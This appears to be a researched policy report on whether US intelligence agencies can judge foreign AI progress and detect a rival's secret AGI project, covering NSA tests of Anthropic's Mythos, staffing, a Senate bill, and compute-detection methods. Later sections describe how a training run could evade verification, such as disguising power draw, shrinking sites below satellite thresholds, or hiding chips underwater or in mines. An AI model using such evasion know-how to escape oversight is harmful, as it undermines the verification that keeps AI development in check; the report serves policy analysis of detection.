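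By August the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), which drew on reporting by The New York Times. The agency was using them to test the defences of American military networks and to find out how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The second use lets the NSA see directly what frontier AI adds to hacking, which would help its analysts judge how dangerous a Chinese model with the same skills might be.

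The best-known test, of Anthropic's Mythos model, shows why claims about AI need checking. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who now heads the NSA. An unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). But the official said that finding some of them within hours didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time, according to Reuters (*Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems*, 2026).

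Finding a vulnerability is very different from completing a breach, because an attacker still has to exploit the flaw, avoid detection and get the data out. The NSA declined to comment, so the public doesn't know whether Rudd exaggerated, Warner misunderstood him or the official played the result down. In any case, the test shows that the agencies can run a frontier model against real targets, and that a technical result can change a lot on its way to a politician.

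"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August. He didn't name the companies involved or say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" can mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version on the government's own systems, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. An agency with its own copy can study how the model works inside, which it can't do if it only sees the answers from a company's service.

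In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cited Politico. Anthropic didn't give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. An official said that letting the US government test first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the US government should know more than its allies about the latest American models. But the British institute is one of the most experienced testers in the world, and withholding models from it deprives the US of a useful second opinion.

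Open-weight models may be the most useful ones for judging China's AI, because the NSA can download them without anyone's permission, run its secret tests on them and compare the scores with those of American models. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. The White House has left such models out of its program for testing models before release, but the NSA can still test them afterwards. Those tests would be far better evidence of China's position than the scores Chinese companies publish.

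The NSA is also reorganising. General Rudd plans five new organisations within the agency, including one for AI and one for China, according to a press report quoted in *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China* (2026), an article on the partisan website RedState. They should be fully running by mid-January 2027, and some of their directors may come from outside. Separating AI from China could make it harder to study Chinese AI, which falls under both, unless the two organisations work closely together.

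### What the CIA says about AGI

In July 2025 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive, but that the agency was preparing for it. He called it a potential "game changer, if it emerges", and said it could affect cyberattacks and drones in particular. He said the CIA was taking "a very broad look" at different routes to AGI. This work involved its science and technology directorate, its research unit CIA Labs, and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies.

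Ellis's answer reflects well on the CIA. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, so an official who named a year would deserve less trust. Looking beyond large language models also makes sense, because some Chinese researchers hope to reach AGI through robots or by imitating the brain, and an agency that watched only language models could miss their work. But Ellis admitted that the agencies hadn't monitored technological and economic targets well enough in the past.

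John Beieler, then the chief AI officer at ODNI, had been more definite a year earlier, telling The Washington Times (2024) that nobody was close to AGI. In the same interview he said that the agencies had no "really good, consistent way of measuring" how well models performed, because one model might be good at coding and bad at answering questions, while another was the reverse. This weakens his claim about AGI, because it's hard to be sure how far away AGI is without a good measure of how general a model's abilities are.

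The CIA is much further along in using AI. In 2026 it produced its first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic software within two years. Semafor doesn't give the report's subject or any measure of its quality, so the report is stronger evidence that the CIA is willing to experiment than that the result was useful.

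Skill in using AI is also weak evidence of skill in forecasting it. If a CIA system accurately summarised 1,000 intercepted messages an hour, that would show that the model reads well. But a forecast of AGI depends on how fast companies can add chips, which experiments have worked and whether today's methods will keep improving, and the summaries would not contain that information.

Using AI every day helps analysts judge what it can do now. An analyst who has watched models fail at long tasks will ask better questions about an impressive demonstration. But the same experience can mislead an analyst about the future. Someone who learned in 2024 that models couldn't finish a day's programming might have wrongly expected the same of models in 2026.

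### Borrowing the experts

Agencies that lack the right specialists can borrow them. In her statement to the House intelligence committee, Harding accepted that they can't keep "one of every type of scientist on staff". She proposed a reserve of outside experts who had already passed security checks, so that an agency with an urgent question could give them access to classified information for a day. She also wanted intelligence officers to spend a year at an AI company or a similar firm.

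Both ideas have since become policy in some form. The act that gave the AI Security Center its legal basis also required the agencies' exchange program with private employers to cover AI, and raised the longest stay from three years to five. Trump's June memorandum called for a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government. Officials had until 3 October 2026 to start setting it up, so the reserve is too new to have proved much.

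To protect competitors, the exchange program bars private employees on loan to the agencies from seeing trade secrets that would be valuable to their own company. Read strictly, this rule could stop an OpenAI engineer from seeing a training method stolen from a Chinese laboratory, even if an analyst badly wanted the engineer to explain it. University researchers could often help instead, although fewer of them have trained a frontier-scale model.

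Outside companies can also help build the tests. Scale AI, which works with AI developers, and the Commerce Department's testing centre assembled 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions came from experts and Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. The models typically got about half right, and the best got about 67 percent. The test's developers kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them in advance. A government chemist could use the test on a new Chinese model without knowing how to build an AI model.

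Some claims need only arithmetic. Engineers use a rule of thumb for the computing that it takes to train a language model:

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose a Chinese company says it trained a model with 40 billion active parameters (the parts of the model used for each token) on 15 trillion tokens, using 2,000 chips for two months. Under the rule, the training would take about 3.6 trillion trillion calculations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 2,000 of them would need about 52 days, so the claim is plausible.

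If the company had claimed only 200 chips, those chips would have needed about 17 months. Analysts would then suspect hidden chips, a false figure for the training data or a real breakthrough. The rule covers only the final training run, so it can't show how many chips the company used for earlier experiments, though spies might find that out.

Analysts don't have to build frontier models to judge them. They can test the models a company releases, ask people who do build models how these might have been made, and compare the results with secret reporting that outside experts normally can't see. For example, a Chinese company might publish excellent test scores while its engineers complain in intercepted messages that customers find the model unreliable. The NSA could then check whether the model did worse on questions its makers had never seen. An American lab could run the same test but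 wouldn't have the intercepts, and an analyst working alone might not know which of the engineers' complaints were serious.

Analysts who consult AI engineers also have to be willing to change their judgments because of what the engineers say. The Energy Department's specialists were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, but the main text of the estimate gave the opposite judgment.

Outside experts may also have their own interests, as AI companies and chipmakers do in the dispute over chip controls. The agencies can reduce this problem by consulting people with opposing interests separately, asking for reasons that others can check, and recording whose past judgments were right.

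Even honest experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, so an analyst would learn more by asking each of them what signs they would expect to see a year or two beforehand. If those who expect AGI soon and those who think it is decades away name some of the same signs, the agencies can start looking for them in China.

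## The case that they lack the people and the access

Suppose a source tells the CIA that a Chinese laboratory has privately informed Beijing that it has built AGI, and the president wants to know by Friday whether to believe it. The laboratory hasn't released the model, so the NSA has nothing to test. Analysts have a few intercepted messages, some test scores and a rough description of the training method. To interpret these, they would need colleagues who had recently worked on frontier models and knowledge of what American companies can already do. There are good reasons to doubt that the analysts have either.

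### Pay and clearances

No agency publishes how many of its analysts have done machine-learning research. Judging from pay and hiring rules, the number is probably small. In 2021, Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, was already arguing in Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* that the agencies had to make it much easier to hire people who could understand other countries' technology.

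The standard federal pay scale stops at about $197,000 a year in 2026. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. Congress lets the agencies pay more for some scientific posts, but a researcher with several offers would still usually give up a lot of money to work for an agency.

The agencies aren't short of money overall. Congress gave the national intelligence program $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026, $4.8 billion more than the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Hiring 100 researchers at $2 million each would cost $200 million, or about a quarter of one percent of that. The obstacle is the pay rules, and perhaps the difficulty of justifying to voters a government analyst's salary that is five times the president's.

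Some people will accept lower pay to serve their country or to see secrets that no company has. Judging AGI claims might also take only a few dozen specialists. But knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. If an agency hired a researcher in 2024 and kept her away from the laboratories, her expertise would be less useful by 2026. Agencies need a steady supply of people with recent experience, which is harder to arrange than a single round of hiring.

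Security clearances are another obstacle, although a smaller one than they used to be. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says that clearances for new employees have become faster, but it gives no figure. An official figure would be hard to trust, because in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found serious reliability problems in the data that ODNI collects on how long clearances take. Nobody outside government can therefore say how many AI specialists the agencies lose to delays. Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, so faster decisions wouldn't help the many foreign researchers at American laboratories.

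The senators want faster clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which let someone see particular secrets without a full clearance. But they are also nervous about shortcuts, and in the same report they told the Director of National Intelligence to count all interim clearances and other exceptions to the normal checks since 2017, and to keep reporting them every year for five years. If an agency let an OpenAI engineer see a secret Chinese paper at short notice, it would probably have to include her in that count.

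### The people who left

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 posts from the CIA over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. The agencies haven't published a breakdown of departures by skill. A hundred departures might include no AI specialists, or the only five people who could read a Chinese paper on training methods and notice what was missing. The totals are weak evidence about the agencies' ability to judge AI, though they make it less likely that managers had spare posts for a new subject.

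The cuts at ODNI are better documented. In August 2025 Gabbard, then the director, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. She planned to cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save more than $700 million a year. She closed three centres or merged them into other parts of the office: one on foreign influence, one on cyber threats, and one on biosecurity and the spread of dangerous weapons. She also moved the National Intelligence University to the Defense Department's National Defense University.

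Gabbard also abolished the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*. This unclassified report, published every four years, described how the world might change over the next two decades. The 2021 edition looked ahead to 2040. ODNI said the draft of the next edition had broken the rules of analysis and promoted a political agenda.

Whether or not that was fair, the decision left a gap. The Annual Threat Assessment mostly covers the coming year, and *Global Trends* was the regular public report in which the agencies could discuss a technology that might arrive in 2035. A long-range group can also ask questions nobody else has time for, such as what a Chinese laboratory would do differently in the two years before it reached AGI.

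ODNI's defenders reasonably answer that the office mainly coordinates other agencies, and that most of the analysts who study foreign technology work at the CIA, the DIA and elsewhere. Cutting ODNI by 40 percent therefore doesn't remove 40 percent of the people studying DeepSeek. *Global Trends* didn't depend on deep technical knowledge either, since it had to cover everything from birth rates to the climate. The loss would matter more if Congress gave the National Intelligence Council extra work on AI, as the Senate committee now wants.

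### Models that only the companies have seen

The NSA can download China's open-weight models, but not a model that an American company is still using only internally. The agencies may therefore know more about some parts of the Chinese frontier than about the American one.

This could cause a false alarm. Suppose an American company starts using a new model for its own research in January and shows it to the NSA in June. In March, a spy reports that a Chinese laboratory has a model that can run experiments for a week without help. No American model on sale in March can do this, so analysts tell the president that China may have taken the lead. But the American company's staff have already been using something better for two months. The 30 days of voluntary early access wouldn't prevent this mistake, because they come near the end of the process.

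Access to the finished model wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a company demonstrates an AI system that designed a new chip from start to finish. That would be astonishing if the system succeeded on its first attempt, but much less so if it failed 199 times and engineers picked out the one design that worked. An analyst would need the company's records to know which had happened. An analyst would also need them to check a claim that AI has started to improve itself, because the evidence would be in the pace of the company's research, how often its staff stepped in, and how much computing they used.

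The Senate committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government engages AI companies about foreign spying. This complaint is narrower, but it suggests that the agencies lack close relations with the companies even on a subject where both sides want to cooperate. The senators told counterintelligence officials at ODNI and the FBI to write a strategy for exchanging information with AI companies, including about foreign attempts to copy their models. Companies would take part voluntarily.

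The agencies' access can also depend on politics. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The NSA was still experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos models in August. No comparable public evidence exists for the CIA or the smaller agencies, so some of them may have lost access, kept it quietly or switched to a competitor. If analysts lost access to even one leading laboratory, they couldn't be sure they had tested the best American model.

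Analysts can reject a false AGI claim more easily than they can confirm a true one. They can dismiss a claim if the laboratory had far too few chips, if its engineers contradict it in private, or if the model fails a simple test. None of these checks requires inside access to an American company. To confirm a claim, analysts would have to rule out tricks, luck and hidden human help, and then judge whether the system could handle tasks that nobody had tried yet. In the example of the secret Chinese model, they might only be able to say by Friday that they can't rule the claim out, which would be correct but of little use to a president.

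### A rival's progress, compared with what?

Suppose analysts discover that China will install two million advanced AI chips next year. How alarming that is depends on whether American companies are installing one million or ten million. Intelligence agencies are good at finding the Chinese number, but their ordinary reports don't include the American one.

*Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a January 2025 memo to the incoming administration from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposed regular "net assessments" comparing American and foreign technology as a remedy. The National Intelligence Council and an ODNI office for economic security and emerging technology would decide which technologies mattered most, then organise the comparisons, drawing on companies in the United States and allied countries. They would brief Congress and the public each year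 alongside the Annual Threat Assessment.

The think tank wanted the results to help move some technology topics into the top two tiers of the agencies' list of priorities. It argued that most intelligence resources still went to traditional threats, and that outsiders had overtaken the agencies on some subjects, including Chinese chip production. So it also wanted the council to keep a library of the best outside research and share it with the president and other officials, including through the President's Daily Brief.

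That last idea would cost little and would have been useful in 2026, when private researchers published a great deal on Chinese chips and ODNI published nothing. The claim that outsiders are ahead is harder to judge because the think tank couldn't use a public memo to compare their work with the agencies' secret analysis. The think tank had also long argued that the agencies should pay more attention to technology.

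Annual net assessments would have problems of their own. A frank public version would show Beijing where the United States thought it was weak. American companies might exaggerate their lead to please investors, or exaggerate the Chinese threat to win subsidies and export controls. Some Americans would object to an intelligence office keeping files on the abilities of American companies, even if the companies had volunteered the information. Publishing ranges instead of exact figures and checking companies' claims against independent tests could reduce some of these problems.

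The government has taken some steps similar to those in the proposal. The AI Action Plan called for regular comparisons of AI adoption, and Trump's June memorandum gave foreign AI a higher priority. Officials may not have been following the proposal, since others had made similar suggestions. ODNI did not publish a technology net assessment alongside its threat assessment in March 2026. A secret one may exist, but it wouldn't give Congress and the public the yearly briefing that the think tank wanted.

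### What the Senate committee would change

The committee's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, deals with several of these shortages. The U.S. Senate text has eleven sections on AI, most of them about how the agencies use it or protect it. These are the proposals that would help most with judging foreign AI:

| Shortage | Proposal | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
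| Staff with experience of AI companies | Up to ten technology fellows a year (section 605) | Fellows from ODNI, the State Department and the Energy Department |
| Access to unreleased models | A research test-bed at the AI Security Center (section 704) | Models whose makers say no |
| Comparison with American companies | An assessment before AI exports (section 709) | A regular comparison that doesn't wait for an export decision |

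Under the fellowship, the CIA, the NSA, the DIA and the two agencies that run spy satellites and study their images could each send two employees a year to technology companies or similar organisations. Fellows would stay for one year and then have to work for the government for two years. Those who left early without a good reason would have to repay the cost. After three years, about ten people would be at companies and another 20 would be back at their agencies, completing their required service.

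Twenty well-chosen people could make a real difference, but the bill doesn't reserve any places for AI, so a satellite specialist who spent a year at a rocket company would qualify. The agencies' directors of science and technology would set the selection criteria, and they may prefer engineers who build collection systems to analysts who judge foreign laboratories. The senators would also abolish the annual reports to Congress on the existing staff exchanges with companies, which would make it harder to learn whether such placements work.

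Other parts of the bill could make expertise scarcer. Section 303 would close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit within 90 days of enactment. Congress created the unit to help agencies find and adopt commercial technology, so closing it would hurt agencies' use of AI more than their study of Chinese AI. The same section would end ODNI's foreign languages program and repeal a framework for training people in more than one discipline. Those cuts may matter more. An analyst of Chinese AI should be able to read a technical paper in Chinese, and the disagreement over whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* means AGI or general-purpose AI shows that even good translation software leaves some questions of meaning open. Individual agencies have their own language training, which would soften the loss.

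Section 304 would write the intelligence university's move to the National Defense University into law. The senators support the move, but they listed "many unanswered questions", such as whether ODNI would still help pay for students, teachers and research. They gave the two sides 90 days after enactment to agree on the answers.

A less noticed provision, Section 604, could limit the National Intelligence Council's use of outside experts. It would stop ODNI from using its main management account to pay for joint analysis with American think tanks and charities that have taken money from a foreign government, other than those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The same limit would apply to the council's legal power to hire experts by contract. The senators' worry about foreign influence is understandable, but the wording covers any tax-exempt charity, including most private universities,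 and sets no minimum amount or time limit. A university that once accepted a small research grant from Japan could lose the chance to help the council assess a Chinese model.

The test-bed in section 704 would give academic and company researchers a secure place to study AI security at a subsidised price. They could test unreleased models with the developers' consent. Other federal agencies could use it if they covered the costs. The NSA could restrict publication only to protect classified information or a company's secrets, so some results might reach the public, unlike those of the government's secret cyber tests.

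The weak point is that companies have to consent. A company proud of its model's security would have good reason to take part, but one that had just found something alarming might not. The senators also told the NSA to rely as far as possible on computing resources set up under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It isn't clear how many of those resources would be available.

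Two smaller provisions concern the quality of analysis. Section 703 would require the agencies' AI officers to review the tests they use on models and keep them suited to what the models can do. This would help with the lack of consistent measurement that John Beieler described in 2024. Section 603 would turn the main rules for analysts into law, so that a future director couldn't quietly drop them. Where appropriate, analysts would have to list signs that would change their minds. They would also have to add a section explaining their methods to any product of 300 words or more. The President's Daily Brief would be exempt from the methods section, although it is probably where a president would first read that a rival might have AGI.

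### An assessment before every export

Section 709, the most ambitious of the AI provisions, would bar the Commerce Department from granting a licence to export AI technology until at least 90 days after the National Intelligence Council had sent the president and Congress's intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks. The same requirement would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The council would work with the CIA, the NSA and the State Department's analysts. The assessment would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex.

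The senators said in their report that they knew of no formal way to ensure that such an assessment reached the president before a major export. They argued that a single bad decision could weaken American military advantages for years, because chips and model weights are hard to take back once they leave the country.

For each decision, the council would have to assess whether the buyer's country controls its own exports well, whether it has ties to China or Russia, and what would happen if the technology leaked. It would also have to judge how a leak would affect America's competitive advantage in frontier AI, especially relative to Chinese and Russian progress. To do that properly, its analysts would need to estimate the size of that advantage, which is part of a net assessment, though the bill never uses the term.

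The amount of work could be a serious problem. The section covers American model weights, advanced AI chips and all equipment for making semiconductors, with no exception for small sales or close allies. Suppose 100 licences a year needed an assessment and each took two analysts a month. That would occupy almost 17 analysts full-time for a year. A council with less support from ODNI than before might respond by copying most of each assessment from the last one, and Congress would then learn little from them. Limiting the rule to large sales, or letting one assessment cover a whole country for a year, would avoid most of this problem.

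The 90-day wait would also affect policy, because an exporter's customer might buy from a competitor in the meantime. People who want tighter controls may accept the lost sale for the sake of a careful decision, while people who want the world to depend on American AI may see it as helping Chinese suppliers.

### Where the bill stands

S. 4615 had not become law by mid-November 2026. The committee approved it by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May and published its explanation on 5 August. The House intelligence committee approved its own version in July. According to ExecutiveGov, the House bill would increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, but not for analysis. It would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and expand the AI Security Center. It would cut off intelligence funding to national laboratories that failed to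 restrict access by citizens of certain countries. That might reduce spying, but it could also keep out useful scientists.

Congress usually passes intelligence bills as part of larger bills. Last year's became Division F of the annual defence authorization act, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. This year's defence act is in trouble. The current Congress has only a few weeks left, because Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over on 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over the size of the defence budget and possible new military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the defence act and defence spending at the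 same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, so a rule about AI exports may have to wait for an agreement on the Pentagon's budget.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members arrive, it will expire and the new Congress will have to start again. The AI sections would have a fair chance of returning, because senior members of both parties voted for them. Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, two of the three senators who voted no, said they objected to certain classified activities and to the committee's refusal to debate them. Wyden also criticised other parts of the bill, but not its sections on AI. Even if the bill passed in December, the first technology fellows probably wouldn't return to their agencies until 2028.

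## Could a rival's AGI project be detected?

To detect a government's secret AGI project, the agencies would have to notice that a large computing site existed, work out that it was training AI, and then judge whether the goal was AGI. They have good ways of finding a large site, weaker ways of telling what runs inside it, and very few ways of learning what the people in charge want.

### The signs of a large project

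| Sign | How agencies could collect it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and smuggling | Trade data, court cases, sellers' records | A company is expanding its cloud service |
| Buildings and power | Satellite images, electricity records | An ordinary data centre or a factory |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, research papers, travel | A company wants a better chatbot |
| Spending | Public tenders, budgets, company accounts | The government is subsidising industry |
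| Communications | Intercepted calls and messages | Staff are exaggerating to get money |
| Human sources | Recruited employees, officials and suppliers | The source is mistaken or lying |
| Released models | Download and test them | The model is just a good commercial product |

A large project needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so chips are a good place to start looking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. The range spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so a secret project could have 100,000 of them and the estimate would be too imprecise to reveal it.

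Investigators find smuggled chips by comparing records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, though two countries' trade statistics often differ for ordinary reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and other data to identify universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts. Investigators can therefore trace even small purchases when the buyer leaves records, but a secret program would try not to leave any.

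Estimates of national totals are rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates by colleagues at the newsletter. The first added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs, and got 2.8 million. The analyst who made the second estimate admitted to a lot of guesswork and already knew the first result, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Renting computing abroad also makes detection harder because it leaves no new building in China to photograph. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

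According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained an unreleased model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. If the claim was right, the government had identified the training run, the chips and the likely site before the model came out. But DeepSeek is a famous company, so the case doesn't show that the agencies could find a project nobody had heard of.

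Hiring is harder to interpret. A secret project would need people who had trained large models, and analysts might notice if several of them left their companies, stopped publishing and moved to the same city. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. A similar halt in AI publishing would be weaker evidence of a secret project, because companies also stop publishing to protect their products.

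Spending can reveal a project if officials buy openly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of documents that China's armed forces published about their AI purchases, and shows that they buy both AI models and advanced American chips. Strider (2025), a company that sells this kind of research, counted 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres, at least 88 of which had ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions.

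The most secret purchases wouldn't appear in public tenders. Quartz describes a smuggler's $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion, which a big Chinese technology company could hide in its accounts more easily than a ministry could. Sellers' records may then be more useful. Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that a House committee got documents from Nvidia that the committee's chairman said showed extensive technical help to DeepSeek.

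Intercepted communications and human sources are the best ways to learn what a project is for, because engineers have to discuss targets and failures with each other and with their funders. But a careful government would keep those discussions on a closed network, and even a perfect intercept reveals only what the speaker claims. A laboratory director who tells a minister that AGI is a year away may be exaggerating to get a bigger budget.

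*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical spying cheap and spread noise and disinformation widely. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where CIA officers will operate. The most useful sources could therefore become harder to meet.

Released models are easy to test, but laboratories choose which models to release. In one of three scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, China's strongest model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of its power. China already faces this problem with American companies' models. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China commission in April that Beijing would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to learn what it could do.

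### A 145-day training run

A hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can illustrate what a large project would look like from outside. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows how much computing AGI would take.

time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws 140 megawatts (MW).

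A rival's AGI project would be hard to hide if it used a large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre of that size may cover only 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers. These would be unusual on a small building, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. The 10 MW limit comes from a single study, in which a program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with their own satellites.

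The site's purpose is much harder to determine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, says that even a perfect analysis of one may not reveal who uses it. The same chips could serve a shopping app one month and train a secret model the next, without changing how the building looks from above.

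Detailed power readings might help detect a rival's project. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a data centre's power draw shows that it is training AI. The best disguise its researchers found still escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven, but it required 93 percent more compute to get the same result, so a 145-day run would take about 280 days. But a foreign government is unlikely to share such readings without an agreement, and they would show only that the site was training some kind of AI.

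Better algorithms would make the project smaller. If they improve threefold in a year, the same result needs a third of the computing, and the saving compounds if the pace continues:

| When the run starts | Operations needed | Chips for a 145-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| After 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 47 MW |
| After 2 years | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 16 MW |
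| After 3 years | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 5 MW |

After three years, the site is too small for satellites to find reliably. But a country trying to be first wouldn't wait three years to repeat somebody else's result. It would combine the better algorithms with as many chips as it could get. The small site is a bigger worry if a country is trying to catch up in secret or break an agreement. Even then, it would need computing power for experiments beforehand, and many more chips if it wanted to run thousands of copies of the finished system.

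### Why one sign proves little

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a particular site belongs to a secret AGI project. They then discover that it has unusually heavy security, which they expect at 80 percent of such projects and 20 percent of other sites. This discovery raises the chance to only about 17 percent.

For example, if there were 100 such sites, five would be real projects, and four of those would have heavy security. Of the other 95, 19 would have it too. Only four of the 23 sites with heavy security, or 17 percent, would therefore be real projects. The other 19 might belong to banks, weapons makers or companies worried about burglars.

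The same method gives these results for other evidence:

| What analysts find | Chance that the site is a secret AGI project |
|---|---|
| The sign is missing | 1% |
| One sign | 17% |
| Two independent signs of the same strength | 46% |
| Three independent signs of the same strength | 77% |
| One sign seen at 80% of real projects but only 2% of other sites | 68% |

Independent signs of an AGI project are difficult to find. A new power line, cooling towers and a big chip order all indicate a large data centre, so if analysts already know that the site is one, finding all three adds very little evidence of an AGI project. A rarer sign can be stronger evidence than two common ones. For example, few ordinary data centres would receive the best researchers from three competing companies on government orders.

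Five percent may also be too high a starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but this is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. If one site in 500 were a secret AGI project, finding heavy security at a site would raise the chance that it was one from 0.2 percent to 0.8 percent. Heavy security would still be a sensible way to choose which sites to examine next, but telling the president that a site "matches four out of five AGI projects" would be accurate and still badly misleading.

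### Hidden data centres

All this assumes that the agencies know about the site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

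A government could try to hide an AGI project in an underwater data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible but very demanding, mainly because someone would have to replace the chips that fail during long training runs. Satellites could probably detect the construction, and underwater microphones might detect the finished site. Old mines would be more practical, because technicians could reach failed chips on foot. The builders could also disguise the digging as ordinary mining.

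The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, has estimated how much AI compute China could hide under an imagined US-China deal called Plan A. The group is 80 percent confident that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this estimate.

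Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects the two governments to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the world had 100 million chips, the missing 1.5 percent would still be 1.5 million. The group's middle estimate for the secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 15 times as many as in the 145-day example.

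These estimates also assume that auditors and inspectors are checking where chips go. Without a deal, the agencies would have less access, but China would have less reason to hide anything. It could openly build a huge data centre and say it was for cloud computing.

### Can governments see each other's projects?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an influential theory of how to prevent a war over AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every country expects this, none of them tries. The theory works only if rivals detect the bid in time and don't mistake something harmless for one.

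The three think a rival's AGI project could usually be detected. They refer to the "relative ease" of spying on such a project and expect large data centres to be hard to miss. They also want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

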